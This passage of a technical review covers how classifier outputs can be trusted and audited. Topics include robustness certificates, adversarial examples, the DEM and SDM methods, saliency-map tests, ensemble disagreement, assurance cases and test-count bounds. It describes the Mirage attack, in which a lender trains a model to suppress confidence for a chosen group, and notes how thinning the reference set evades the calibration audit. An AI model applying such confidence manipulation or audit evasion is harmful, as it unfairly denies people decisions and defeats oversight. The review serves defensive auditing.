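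The review recommends stating the requirement in numbers, such as the highest acceptable rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection. The ratio of false alarms to real ones also depends on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show something new. A detector that performs like the average uncertainty-based one in Li and colleagues' experiments would flag fewer than 40 of them, along with 495 familiar images. Operators who see more than twelve false alarms for every real one may start ignoring the alarms.

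An unfamiliar input may be harmless. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but a general detector may raise an alarm because the images look different. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still be unsafe if the remaining 1% includes serious hazards. The review therefore favours using several kinds of monitoring and analysing how each missed alarm would affect the whole system. It seems right to treat an alarm from a current detector as a reason to check, and the absence of one as only weak evidence that the input is familiar.

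### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration that makes a network give a wrong answer. The change can be invisible in an image or inaudible in a recording. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that such alterations take little computation to produce but rarely occur by chance, so tests with ordinary noise do not reveal them.

Small changes to an image can have large effects because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528. Suppose that changing any one of them moves the gap between two logits by 0.02 per unit of change. If someone changes every number by 0.001 in whichever direction narrows the gap, the gap shrinks by about 3, which is enough to close the gap between logits of 4 and 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by less than 0.01.

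The best-known defence, adversarial training, searches for the most damaging small change to each training example and trains the network to classify the altered version correctly. It makes networks harder to fool but gives no guarantee, because the search may miss the worst change. Brau and colleagues describe a history of defences that worked against known attacks but failed against stronger ones found later.

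### Certificates of stability

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated radius can alter the predicted class. The radius usually limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the input.

Exact verification tries to prove this by treating the network as a system of mathematical constraints, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so it becomes impractical for large ones. A faster method limits how strongly the network can react to its input. If a change of size r can never change the logits by more than L × r, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the certified radius is

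(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 × L)

With logits of 4, 1 and 0 and L = 1, the radius is about 2.1. For an ordinary network, the only estimate of L that takes little computation is the product of the limits for each layer, which can be very large. If each of ten layers can double a difference, the estimate is 1,024 and the radius shrinks to 0.002. Developers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a difference, and train them to produce wide gaps between the logits.

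Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) credits its guarantee to Cohen and colleagues (2019). The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins at least a share pA of all possible noisy copies, and every other class wins at most pB, the certified radius is

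R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For pA = 0.99 it gives about 2.33, and for pB = 0.01 about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar inputs overlap. If someone moves the input by 0.5, one standard deviation of the noise, the classifier must still assign at least 91% of the copies to the top class. At a distance of 1.16, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and another class could have an equal share.

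A computer can only estimate pA from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the user accepts a chance of 0.1%. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, pA is at least 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. If 1,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.23. Each certificate therefore requires hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. It applies to the majority answer across noisy copies, not to the network's answer on the original input.

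A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a classifier calls a melanoma benign by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will also call every slightly altered version benign. The radius of a Lipschitz certificate grows with the gap between the logits, so a very confident error can get a larger radius than a correct answer given with low confidence. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label while the classifier is in use.

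The radii are also much smaller than the changes described at the start of this section, such as those caused by a cloud or a new scanner. If each number in a 224 by 224 colour image runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 covers a change of 0.0026 to every number, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a classifier both gets right and can certify at a given radius. Two results from 2026 show rapid improvement:

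- Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built Lipschitz networks with one to two billion weights, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.
- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 84% and 86% on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of noise, compared with 70% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The radius was 0.5, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers.

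The smoothing method gains speed by replacing the network near each input with a linear approximation, so its certificates are only as sound as that approximation. At a radius of 3, the reported result is 81%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. An improvement this large makes the accuracy of the approximation especially important.

### Vetting one output by altering its input

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, use random changes to decide whether to trust a single answer. They designed the method for aerospace, where regulators have no established way to certify a neural network. Their idea is that an adversarial example occupies a small pocket of wrong answers, so further random changes will often push it out again. The method works as follows:

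1. Classify the input.
2. Make 1,000 copies, changing every number in each copy by a random amount up to a limit ε.
3. Count how many copies get the same class as the original.
4. Accept the answer if the count is above a threshold, and otherwise send the case to a person.

Each class has its own ε and threshold. The researchers chose them by trying many combinations on correctly classified images and tampered versions of them. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals, and analysing an input took less than 0.003 seconds on a laptop.

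In tests of two networks on CIFAR-10, DEM flagged 86% to 99% of tampered images, depending on the class and the network, while an earlier detector, LID, flagged only 30% to 57%. But DEM's acceptance of genuine images varied more, from 50% to 99%, compared with 74% to 92% for LID. On one network, DEM accepted 99% of genuine frog images and flagged 99% of tampered ones. For cats, it flagged 91% of tampered images but accepted only 51% of genuine ones, so a person would have to review about half of the correct cat answers.

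Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards. They suggest that the best classes do, but the test cannot support that claim. They cite a limit of one per billion operating hours for the most serious failures. Assuming that each miss caused a failure, a detector that misses 1% of tampered inputs would stay within this limit only if such inputs appeared less than once in ten million hours.

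Before the test, the researchers removed every image that the networks had misclassified without tampering. The results therefore do not show whether DEM catches ordinary errors, which made up 12% to 16% of the networks' answers. The tampered test images also came from the same kind of attack as those used to set the thresholds. An attacker who knew about DEM could search for an alteration that keeps producing the same wrong answer when the image is randomly changed, but the experiments did not include such an attack.

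## How can a single output be audited?

DEM, like most of the methods so far, ends in a decision to accept an answer or send the case to a person. Someone who has to examine that answer later, such as a second doctor or a defence lawyer, also needs evidence about the case that they can check themselves, a way to dispute the answer, and proof that the institution followed the procedure it describes.

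In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) match different kinds of explanation to the people who need them. A doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction needs it explained at the time, while a patient who challenges the prediction needs an explanation afterwards. A regulator may want an explanation of the whole model.

They also distinguish describing a prediction from justifying it. Software may show that a dark border on a mole counted heavily towards "malignant". The network gave the border that weight because doing so helped it answer accurately in training, using data and criteria that people chose. It is for those people to say whether the border should have counted. An audit can therefore show how an output arose without settling whether it is right.

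### Auditing by training example

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, proposes a replacement for softmax that bases confidence partly on earlier cases an auditor can look up. The method, SDM for short, leaves the original network's weights alone. It adds a small network, called an adaptor, that turns the original features into a new feature vector and new logits. For each input it then finds three quantities:

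- **Similarity (q).** The method sorts the training examples by their distance from the new input, nearest first. It counts how many in a row the classifier got right and put in the class it now predicts. If the eight nearest examples pass and the ninth does not, q is 8.
- **Distance (d).** The method measures the distance to the nearest training example, then finds the share of calibration cases that were farther from theirs. It does this separately for each class and keeps the lowest share. An input farther away than every calibration case has a d of 0.
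- **Magnitude (z).** These are the adaptor's logits.

The score for class i is

SDM_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

Ordinary softmax is the special case in which 2 + q equals *e* and d equals 1. For logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives the top class 0.88 whatever the training data contain. SDM gives these scores:

| Matching examples (q) | Distance value (d) | Score for the top class |
|---|---|---|
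| 8 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Because d is a rank among calibration cases, about half of familiar inputs have a d below 0.5. The method therefore lowers the scores of many familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Even with no matching examples, large logits produce a high score, and logits of 10 and 0 would give 0.999. Schmaltz therefore adds a second requirement, based on the quantity

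q′ = min(q, (2 + q)^p)

where p is the SDM score of the predicted class. If q is 8 and p is 0.72, q′ is about 5.2. If q is 0, so is q′, and the method refuses the case however large the logits are.

The method sets the minimum q′ for a 95% target by raising it step by step and dropping the calibration cases that fall below it. It stops when, in every class, the model gives the true class a score of at least 0.95 in 95% of the remaining cases. A new answer must reach both this minimum and a score threshold for its class. If no minimum works, the method rejects every answer, and the developer knows that the model or the data are too weak for the target.

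In one of Schmaltz's experiments the minimum was 52.2, so every accepted answer had at least 53 matching training examples in a row. A second doctor could judge whether those examples resemble her patient's scan, and might also find that some are mislabelled. In an earlier paper on the method, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, Schmaltz (2025) reports finding previously undetected labelling errors in MMLU-Pro, a carefully checked set of exam questions.

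After a successful dispute, a hospital can add the corrected case to the stored examples without retraining. This changes q and d for similar patients later on, but not their predicted class.

The neighbouring examples affect how much confidence the answer gets, but they are not the reason the network chose it. As long as d is above 0, the network picks the class with the largest logit, whatever the neighbours are. The count q is also fragile, since one mislabelled nearest neighbour sets it to 0 even if the next hundred match.

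Like CANARY, SDM fails to flag a melanoma whose features resemble an ordinary mole's, and gives it a high q, a high d and a confident "benign". But a dermatologist can compare the melanoma's picture with the matching pictures and may see a difference that the network did not detect.

### SDM on film reviews and social media posts

Schmaltz tested the method on Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, using it to classify texts as positive or negative. He used 18,000 film reviews for training and calibration, then tested the system on 1,583 other reviews and 4,750 social media posts. The target was 95% accuracy among accepted answers. The comparison methods accepted any answer with a confidence of at least 0.95.

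| Method | Reviews accepted | Accuracy on those | Posts accepted | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 with temperature scaling | 90% | 95% | 79% | 84% |
| Ordinary adaptor with temperature scaling | 83% | 99% | 7% | 87% |
| SDM | 68% | 99% | about 1% | 100% |

Of the three, only SDM met the target on the posts, but it did so by rejecting about 99% of them, along with 32% of the reviews. On the posts, it mainly detected unfamiliar text. Its rejections included more than 4,000 correct answers, since the SDM adaptor classified 88% of the posts correctly when none were rejected.

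The perfect accuracy also rests on only about 48 posts, 1% of the 4,750. A system that gets all 48 right could still have a true error rate as high as 6%, by the same 95% bound that a hospital can use for a refusal threshold. The comparison would be more informative if every method had accepted the same share of posts. A Bayesian final layer, for example, accepted about 7% and got 94% of them right.

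A harder test used 245 true-or-false statements. With Phi-3.5, SDM accepted answers to 12% of them, and all were correct, but none of the accepted answers was "false". With Mixtral, a larger model, SDM found no workable minimum at a target of 95% and accepted nothing. At a target of 94%, it accepted answers to about a fifth of the statements and 96% of those were correct, but of the ten or so statements it called false, only 80% were actually false.

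The 95% target is not a guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's. The procedure trains the adaptor ten times and uses the same calibration cases to pick the best version and to set the minimum q′ and the thresholds. Schmaltz says that the accepted cases only approximately meet the assumptions behind his class-by-class target.

All these results come from the method's inventor, who works at Reexpress AI, a company that offers a tool that uses SDM to check language models' answers. No independent test seems to have appeared. The published experiments cover text, so it is unknown how well the method would work on medical scans.

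### Interpretable models and prototypes

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes if an interpretable model, one whose actual calculation a person can follow, can do the job. Her main objection to explaining a black box afterwards is that the explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of defendants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell which group he is in.

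Developers often reply that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin disputes this for data made up of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record. Her example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that some American courts use. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites separate evidence that COMPAS did no better than a model with two features.

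A 19-year-old man can confirm that the first rule applies to him, and his lawyer can argue that age and sex should not decide his bail. They could do neither with a secret score. The rule fully explains how the prediction was made and makes clear what he can object to, but it does not show that he will be arrested again.

Her argument is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Prototype networks are an attempt to extend it to them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, 2019) describes the best-known design, in which each class has several prototypes, each corresponding to a patch of a training image. To classify a photograph of a bird, the network compares patches of the photograph with every prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results to get a logit for each species. If two prototypes for one species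 have similarities of 3 and 2 and weights of 1, they add 5 to its logit.

The prototypes in such a network produce the class, whereas the examples in SDM only adjust the confidence. An auditor can therefore trace a wrong answer to the comparison that caused it, but she still has to trust the similarities, because the network computes them from its own features. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that imperceptible noise or ordinary image compression could greatly change which patches the network treated as alike. An explanation that two patches look alike may therefore describe the computation accurately without matching any resemblance a person can see.

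### Explanations added afterwards

Most deep networks in use are not interpretable in Rudin's sense, so developers add explanations to them. For images, a common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. A doctor can use one to catch an obvious fault, such as the reliance on chest tubes described earlier.

A map that highlights the right area is much weaker evidence. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky gets almost the same map for the answer "husky" as for "flute". Both maps show which part of the image the network used, but not why that part favours one answer. If a map highlights a mole under the answer "benign", a doctor learns only that the network used the mole.

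Some saliency maps do not reflect what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. A faithful map should have changed completely, because the network had lost everything it had learned. Some popular methods passed this test, but others produced much the same maps as before, which mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

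An auditor should therefore ask for such a test before relying on any explanation. McDermid and colleagues warn that explanations presented as more rigorous or complete than they are create unjustified trust. They still find explanations useful for challenging a prediction, because an explanation can help to find an error. For example, a map that shows a network using a ruler beside a mole gives the auditor good reason to doubt the prediction.

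Even an accurate view of a network's internals would not show whether its outputs are right. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues in which a model's internal representations contained information about hazards that often did not affect its output. The gap between the information it represented and the information its output reflected was 53 percentage points.

### Disagreement as a reason for review

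An auditor can also check, without examining the network's internals, whether another equally accurate model would have given the same answer. The ovarian tumour study described earlier found that the answer for one patient can depend heavily on which model a hospital chose.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) gives a rule for sending cases to an expert when a decision has two possible answers. The rule combines the ensemble margin, which reflects how clearly the models' combined score favours one answer, with how much each model's output moves under small random changes to its internal representation of the input.

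Suppose five models give each of two loan applicants an average score of 0.80 for "will repay". Under small changes, the first applicant's scores stay between 0.78 and 0.82, while the second's range from 0.45 to 0.95. The second answer is much less stable, so the rule is more likely to send it for review.

Such an audit can send a correct output for review or miss an error. The number of correct outputs reviewed is the audit cost, and the number of errors missed is the audit risk. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the rule sends 150 cases for review, of which 80 are errors. The audit cost is then 70 correct outputs, and the audit risk is 20 missed errors.

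Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule on language tasks and on tables of facts, using fine-tuned language models for the tables. Ensembles left far fewer errors unreviewed than a single model did, but required moderately more reviews. Fairly small ensembles came close to the results expected from the full set of equally good models. Where the results differed, the small ensembles typically led to fewer unnecessary reviews but missed more errors.

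Banerjee and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the models behave, that an answer which is highly consistent across the full set of models will very probably look consistent in a small ensemble. This protects a person from an audit that depends on which five models the institution happened to train. But the theorem does not show that a consistent answer is correct. They also assume that the expert who reviews a case always labels it correctly.

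Disagreement among models is more useful than agreement to someone disputing a decision. If half of a lender's equally accurate models would have approved a loan, the applicant can argue that her refusal was arbitrary, though she cannot conclude from this that it was wrong.

### Proving that nobody suppressed the confidence

All these audits rely on the institution to report its model's outputs honestly, which the dishonest lender mentioned earlier does not do. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) explains how such a lender could carry out the Mirage attack and how an auditor could detect it. The work is also a chapter of Rabanser's thesis.

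Mirage trains the model normally on most people but gives it a different target for the chosen group. With C classes, the target is

(1 − ε)/C for each wrong class, and ε + (1 − ε)/C for the right one

For a yes-or-no decision with ε = 0.2, the attacked model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. It still picks the right answer, but everyone in the targeted group falls below a confidence threshold of 0.9, so they are all refused. In a test on loan records, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans. Accuracy for them was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it.

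A proof that the lender ran its model correctly would not expose this. Rabanser and colleagues show that someone can build a network that behaves exactly like another except for altered confidence in a chosen region, so running that network correctly still gives a misleading score in that region.

They therefore test calibration, with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The audit works as follows:

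1. The lender commits to its model, which fixes the weights without showing them to anyone.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender proves, case by case, that the committed model produced the stated scores.
4. The proof sorts the cases into confidence bins and compares confidence with accuracy in each.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a limit that both sides know.

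Checking every bin matters because an average can hide a large gap in a small group. In a test on photographs, the attack targeted willow trees, which made up 1% of the images, and the gap in the targeted bin was 0.58. The ECE over all images also rose, from 0.066 to 0.182, but changing the scores of 1% of the images can change it by only about 0.02. Most of the rise must have come from side effects on other images, which a more careful attacker might avoid.

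The time and communication needed for a proof depend on the size of the model. A proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, so 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes. For a ResNet-50 that estimates age from photographs of faces, each proof would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication, so 1,000 faces would take almost four days on the laptop used in the study. Auditors of image classifiers would need more computers or a smaller reference set, and a smaller set makes it easier to miss a targeted group.

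Removing more members of the targeted group from the reference set made the attack much harder to detect. A failed audit does not prove manipulation. To connect the audit to one refusal, the lender would also have to prove that the same committed model processed that application.

This method gives the strongest proof of any described here that an institution followed a stated procedure, but it gives no evidence about whether a particular applicant would have repaid her loan.

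### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues argue that an institution's permission to use a model should not depend on explaining the model's internals. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues propose that developers publish a similar record, called Verification Coverage, for each use of an AI system.

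The name suggests the percentage of outputs that someone has checked, but the measure is a profile of six safeguards:

- **Domain coverage:** the share of real use that falls within the approved purpose.
- **Verifier strength:** whether some formal, empirical or institutional check exists for the outputs.
- **Monitoring:** a statistically sound plan for detecting failures and drift after release.
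- **Accountability:** a named party who is responsible.
- **Contestability:** a documented way for affected people to get reasons and appeal, with records of response times and results.
- **Revocation:** stated conditions for withdrawing the system, and a person who decides.

Each safeguard scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it is not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a system with excellent tests but no appeal process gets 0 and may not be used. A weighted average could hide the missing safeguard. An overall score of 1 only allows an institution to consider the system.

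Konrad and colleagues illustrate the idea by rating existing rules, mostly American ones, in five fields:

| Field | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Appeal | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
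| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

The researchers based these marks on their own judgement, not on measurements. The low mark for monitoring in medicine has the clearest support. A 2024 review found a prospective study of performance after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 approved AI devices.

A person with a complaint can use the profile to find out who is responsible and where to appeal, but it contains no information about her own result. A score of 1 shows only that a safeguard exists, so an appeal process that never overturns a decision could earn the same score as one that often does.

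The strict minimum may also be hard to apply. Every field in the table has at least one low rating, so if a low rating counted as 0, the rule would block AI from consequential decisions in all five until someone repaired the weakest safeguard. Konrad and colleagues would probably accept that for criminal justice, where they find the stakes high and the checks weak. But a hospital whose classifier finds cancers that its doctors miss could reasonably argue for using it while the monitoring improves.

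## How can a classifier be shown reliable enough?

A hospital that wants to act on a classifier's answers without a doctor checking each one has to show that wrong answers are rare enough. The acceptable error rate depends on the use. One error in 1,000 may be acceptable for deciding who gets a second scan, whereas aircraft makers must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. The lower the acceptable rate, the more tests a developer needs to demonstrate it, and the number soon becomes unrealistic.

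### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a classifier's true error rate is p, and a developer tests it on n independent cases drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, the developer can rule out every error rate at which such a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of p that solves

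(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without an error, the developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.3%. This confidence describes the test and is unrelated to the classifier's own scores. The calculation is the zero-error case of the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use to guarantee a refusal threshold.

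The table gives the approximate number of tests needed to rule out a given error rate. The developer has to choose this number before testing starts, because testing until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

| Error rate to rule out | With no errors | With 1 error | With 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million |
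| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 17 billion |

Even a classifier that meets the target may fail the test. One with an error rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million cases without a mistake. For a 90% chance, a classifier would need an error rate of about one in 28 million.

The labels also have to be more accurate than the classifier. If 1 in 1,000 labels is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to make about 3,000 errors in 3 million tests, and someone will have to investigate each one.

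These numbers apply to all kinds of error together. A screening programme usually cares most about missed cancers, and only patients with cancer count towards measuring those. To show that a classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancers, the programme must test it on 3,000 cancers without a miss. If 1% of the people screened have cancer, that means screening about 300,000 people. Showing the same separately for women under 40, or for one type of scanner, would require another 3,000 cancers from that group.

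### Updates and new settings

A test result applies to one version of a classifier in one setting. Retraining changes the weights, so the new version may get different cases wrong even if its average accuracy is the same. On the strictest view, the count of error-free tests must therefore restart from zero after each retraining.

A hospital can sometimes save part of the evidence by comparing the two versions. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old version was wrong too or the two disagree, so

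new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

Disagreement can be measured without labels. Suppose the old version made no errors in 3,000 tests, which puts its error rate below 0.1%, and the two versions then agree on all of 30,000 unlabelled scans. Their rate of disagreement is below 0.01%, so the new version's error rate is below 0.11%. Each of the first two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so the third holds with at least 90%. This works only for small updates, because a new version that corrects many mistakes will often disagree with the old one, making the bound too loose to be useful.

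A new setting can raise the error rate even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 0.1% of scans from fixed scanners and 5% of scans from portable ones. Its overall error rate is about 0.15% at a hospital where 1% of scans come from portable scanners, and about 1.1% at a hospital where 20% do. The error rate measured at the first hospital would be only about a seventh of the rate at the second.

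### Assurance cases

The statistical bound depends on facts that the test cannot establish, such as whether the cases were representative and the labels correct. An assurance case is a structured document that sets out those facts and the reasons for believing them. It consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which rests on evidence or further claims.

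A hospital might claim that its classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancers among its patients. The case could rest on these smaller claims:

- The classifier missed none of 3,000 cancers in a test (evidence: the test records).
- Those cancers were a random sample of the ones that occur among the hospital's patients (evidence: the sampling procedure and patient records).
- The labels were correct (evidence: biopsies).
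- The hospital runs the version that was tested (evidence: a digital fingerprint of the software).
- Scanners and patients have not changed since (evidence: continuous monitoring).

The case is easier to attack when it is written out like this. A critic could point out that doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so the 3,000 cancers may leave out the ones that are hardest to see. The second claim then fails, and so does the main claim, even though the classifier's test record is perfect.

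Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025) recommend this kind of challenge in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They also stress that engineers must first identify the hazards, the circumstances likely to lead to harm. A case that omits a hazard can be sound in every step and still give unjustified confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a modern method of hazard analysis to a face recognition system used in criminal justice and to a system that monitors drug prescriptions. In both, they found previously unrecognised hazards arising from how people and institutions used the systems.

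### The argument that tests are too weak

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible amount of testing can show that a failure rate is very low. Their main example is commercial aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of a type. This means about one failure in a billion hours, the same limit that DEM, the method of random image changes described earlier, failed to meet.

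If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about 50%. More generally, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of k further hours without a failure is n/(n + k). Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours therefore takes about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take over a century.

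Aircraft makers get around this by examining how the system works. They specify what each part should do, check the design against the specification, and check the program against the design. These checks give them grounds to believe that the system has few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing strengthens that belief. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults. After n hours without a failure, they can expect another 10n, and each year's operating experience can support the claim for the next year.

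Most of the strength of this method comes from the initial 95% confidence that the system has no faults. Even before testing, that confidence implies at least a 95% chance that the system will never fail. In the worst case, n hours of successful tests raise the chance of running for the next 10n hours without failure only to about 96%. Without the initial confidence, the chance after the same tests is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

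Deep networks lack this starting point. Training sets their weights, and nobody understands the result well enough to check it against a specification. A classifier that has made mistakes in testing has faults, so we should have no confidence that it is free of them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that preventing faults cannot be the main way to make systems with learned components safe.

How much this matters for a classifier depends on the target failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe failure rates of around one in 1,000 as weak assurance, one in a million as modest and one in a billion as strong. They count software that analyses medical images or parole applications among systems with a specific function, and accept that tests may be enough for some of these systems. But the tests must be a random sample of real use with correct labels, and they note that typical AI benchmarks do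 not qualify. A hospital could realistically collect 3,000 suitable cases for a common disease, but almost no hospital could collect three million, so the objection already applies at the modest level.

### Guards around the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting less trust in the network by surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can check. One such component, a guard, monitors the network's output while the system runs and steps in if the output breaks a safety rule. For example, a network could fly an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain area. The guard could be an ordinary navigation system that detects when the aircraft is about to leave and steers it back. The safety of the whole system then depends on the guard rather than the network.

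This works when a simple rule separates safe outputs from dangerous ones. Some institutional decisions come close to having such a rule. A lender could require its system to state what would have changed a refusal, such as $5,000 more in income, and an ordinary program could reject any refusal whose stated reason conflicts with the lender's policy. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such explanations can be manipulated.

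There is usually no rule for checking whether a classifier has correctly recognised what an image shows. A program that could tell whether "benign" was the right answer for a scan would itself be a cancer classifier. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem for self-driving cars. A guard without AI can detect an obstacle and brake, but it reacts crudely and misses many dangers. A guard that uses AI to recognise its surroundings has the same weakness as the system it guards.

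A developer could instead use two different networks and accept an answer only if both agree. If each is wrong once in 10,000 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in 100 million cases. But some cases are hard for every network. Suppose all the errors occur in the hardest 1% of cases, where each network is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. Each still has an overall error rate of one in 10,000, but both are wrong together once in a million cases, 100 times as often as if their errors were independent across all cases. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to prove independence by testing, and accept two different networks only as one layer among several.

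Combining outputs can also create new errors. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software switched back and forth several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path.

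Restricting where a classifier operates is probably the most useful of these ideas for a hospital. An ordinary program can read the scanner model and the patient's age from an image file and block any scan outside the tested range. This keeps the network to the conditions for which the hospital has evidence, although the program cannot check whether the network's answer is right. The hospital can also monitor warning signs, which Bloomfield and Rushby call safety performance indicators. If biopsies start to contradict the classifier more often than the assurance case allows, the hospital should review the assurance case before a serious failure occurs.

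### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

Other researchers have tried to get more from each test. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, present a reliability assessment model, a procedure for turning test evidence into an upper bound on the error rate in use. It relies on an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs. The procedure has four steps:

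1. Divide all possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs in use fall into each cell.
3. Estimate how often the classifier gives the wrong label within each cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

In symbols,

error rate = Σ_i (share of inputs in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

This is the calculation used above for fixed and portable scanners, but on a much finer scale. The procedure also tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. If the total is 0.20% with a standard deviation of 0.05%, the 95% upper bound is 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.28%.

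The cells make each labelled case more informative. Every input in a cell has the same label, so a developer can slightly alter one labelled image in many ways and know the right answer for every version. An ordinary robustness test, like the certificates described earlier, checks only that the answer stays the same.

The method also makes it easier to move to a new setting. A second hospital with more portable scanners could keep each cell's error rate and change only the shares, if the error rates within the cells are the same there.

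The difficulty is the number of cells. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on points in a square, each described by two numbers. The closest points with different labels were about 0.004 apart, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Halving the range of each number once would produce 2^3072 cells, a number with 925 digits. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that scale and the shortage of labelled data are serious obstacles.

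The assumption about labels may also fail in medicine. Earlier research found that the distance between photographs of different classes was several times the size of the alterations used in robustness studies. But scans that differ in only a few pixels, as in the earlier tumour example, may need different labels. The procedure also assumes that the available data reflect real use, although developers often collect equal numbers of each class for training.

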